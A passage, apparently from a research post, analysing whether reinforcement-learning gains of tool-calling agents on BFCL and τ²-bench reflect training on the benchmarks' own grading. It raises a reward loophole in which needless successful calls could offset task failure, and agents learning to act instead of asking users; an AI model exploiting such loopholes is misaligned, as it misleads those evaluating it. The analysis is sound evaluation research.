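Because this is a sum, successful calls can make up for failing the task. Ten needless but successful lookups earn about as much as completing it. The agent doesn't seem to have exploited this, since it used fewer turns after training than before.

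### Does the grading resemble the reward?

EnvFactory treats each turn as a separate training example and rewards correct calls and a correct final state. BFCL's multi-turn checker tests for nearly the same things, so part of the gain on BFCL could come from training for the benchmark's success criteria.

Xu and colleagues' results without imitation allow a rough check. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost through reinforcement learning. VitaBench also tests conversational agents and uses a language model as the evaluator.

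| Model size | BFCL single-turn | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | +0.1 | +1.6 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| 4 billion | +0.1 | +7.9 | −0.5 | +5.1 |
| 8 billion | +0.1 | +3.1 | −3.3 | +0.3 |

The multi-turn BFCL score rose at every size, while the τ²-bench score fell at two of the three. This fits the suspicion, but the other columns fit it less well. Half the reward comes from call matching. Single-turn BFCL also uses call matching, but its scores, already around 80% or higher, barely moved. The other half of the reward comes from the final database, which most τ²-bench retail and airline tasks also depend on.

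The behaviour of the simulated user may matter more than the checks. Reinforcement learning in EnvFactory used only exchanges with tools, not conversations with users. An agent trained this way could learn to act instead of asking, which BFCL rewards and τ²-bench often penalises. In Liu and Han's experiment, a one-line instruction that made GPT-5.4 act instead of asking raised its BFCL score by more than the 4-billion-parameter model gained from training. After Xu and colleagues trained that model to imitate runs that included conversations, reinforcement learning raised its τ²-bench score from 25.25% to 30.13%.

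The overlap is greater in the other two projects. Zhong and colleagues trained and tested on the same benchmark with similar checks. Fan and colleagues used τ²-bench's own evaluator as the reward, then tested their agent on τ-Voice, where its success rate rose from 24% to 53%. τ-Voice uses a different simulated caller and speech software but is built on τ²-bench's tasks. The result shows that the agent can handle unfamiliar voices, but not that it would do well under a different definition of success.

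BFCL's two checks can test this, because the program can report them separately. If the EnvFactory model trained only on final states mostly fails the response check, then the mixed reward does better largely because it prepares the agent for that check. If that model also leaves the wrong state more often than the model trained with the mixed reward, then matching also helps the agent reach the correct final state.
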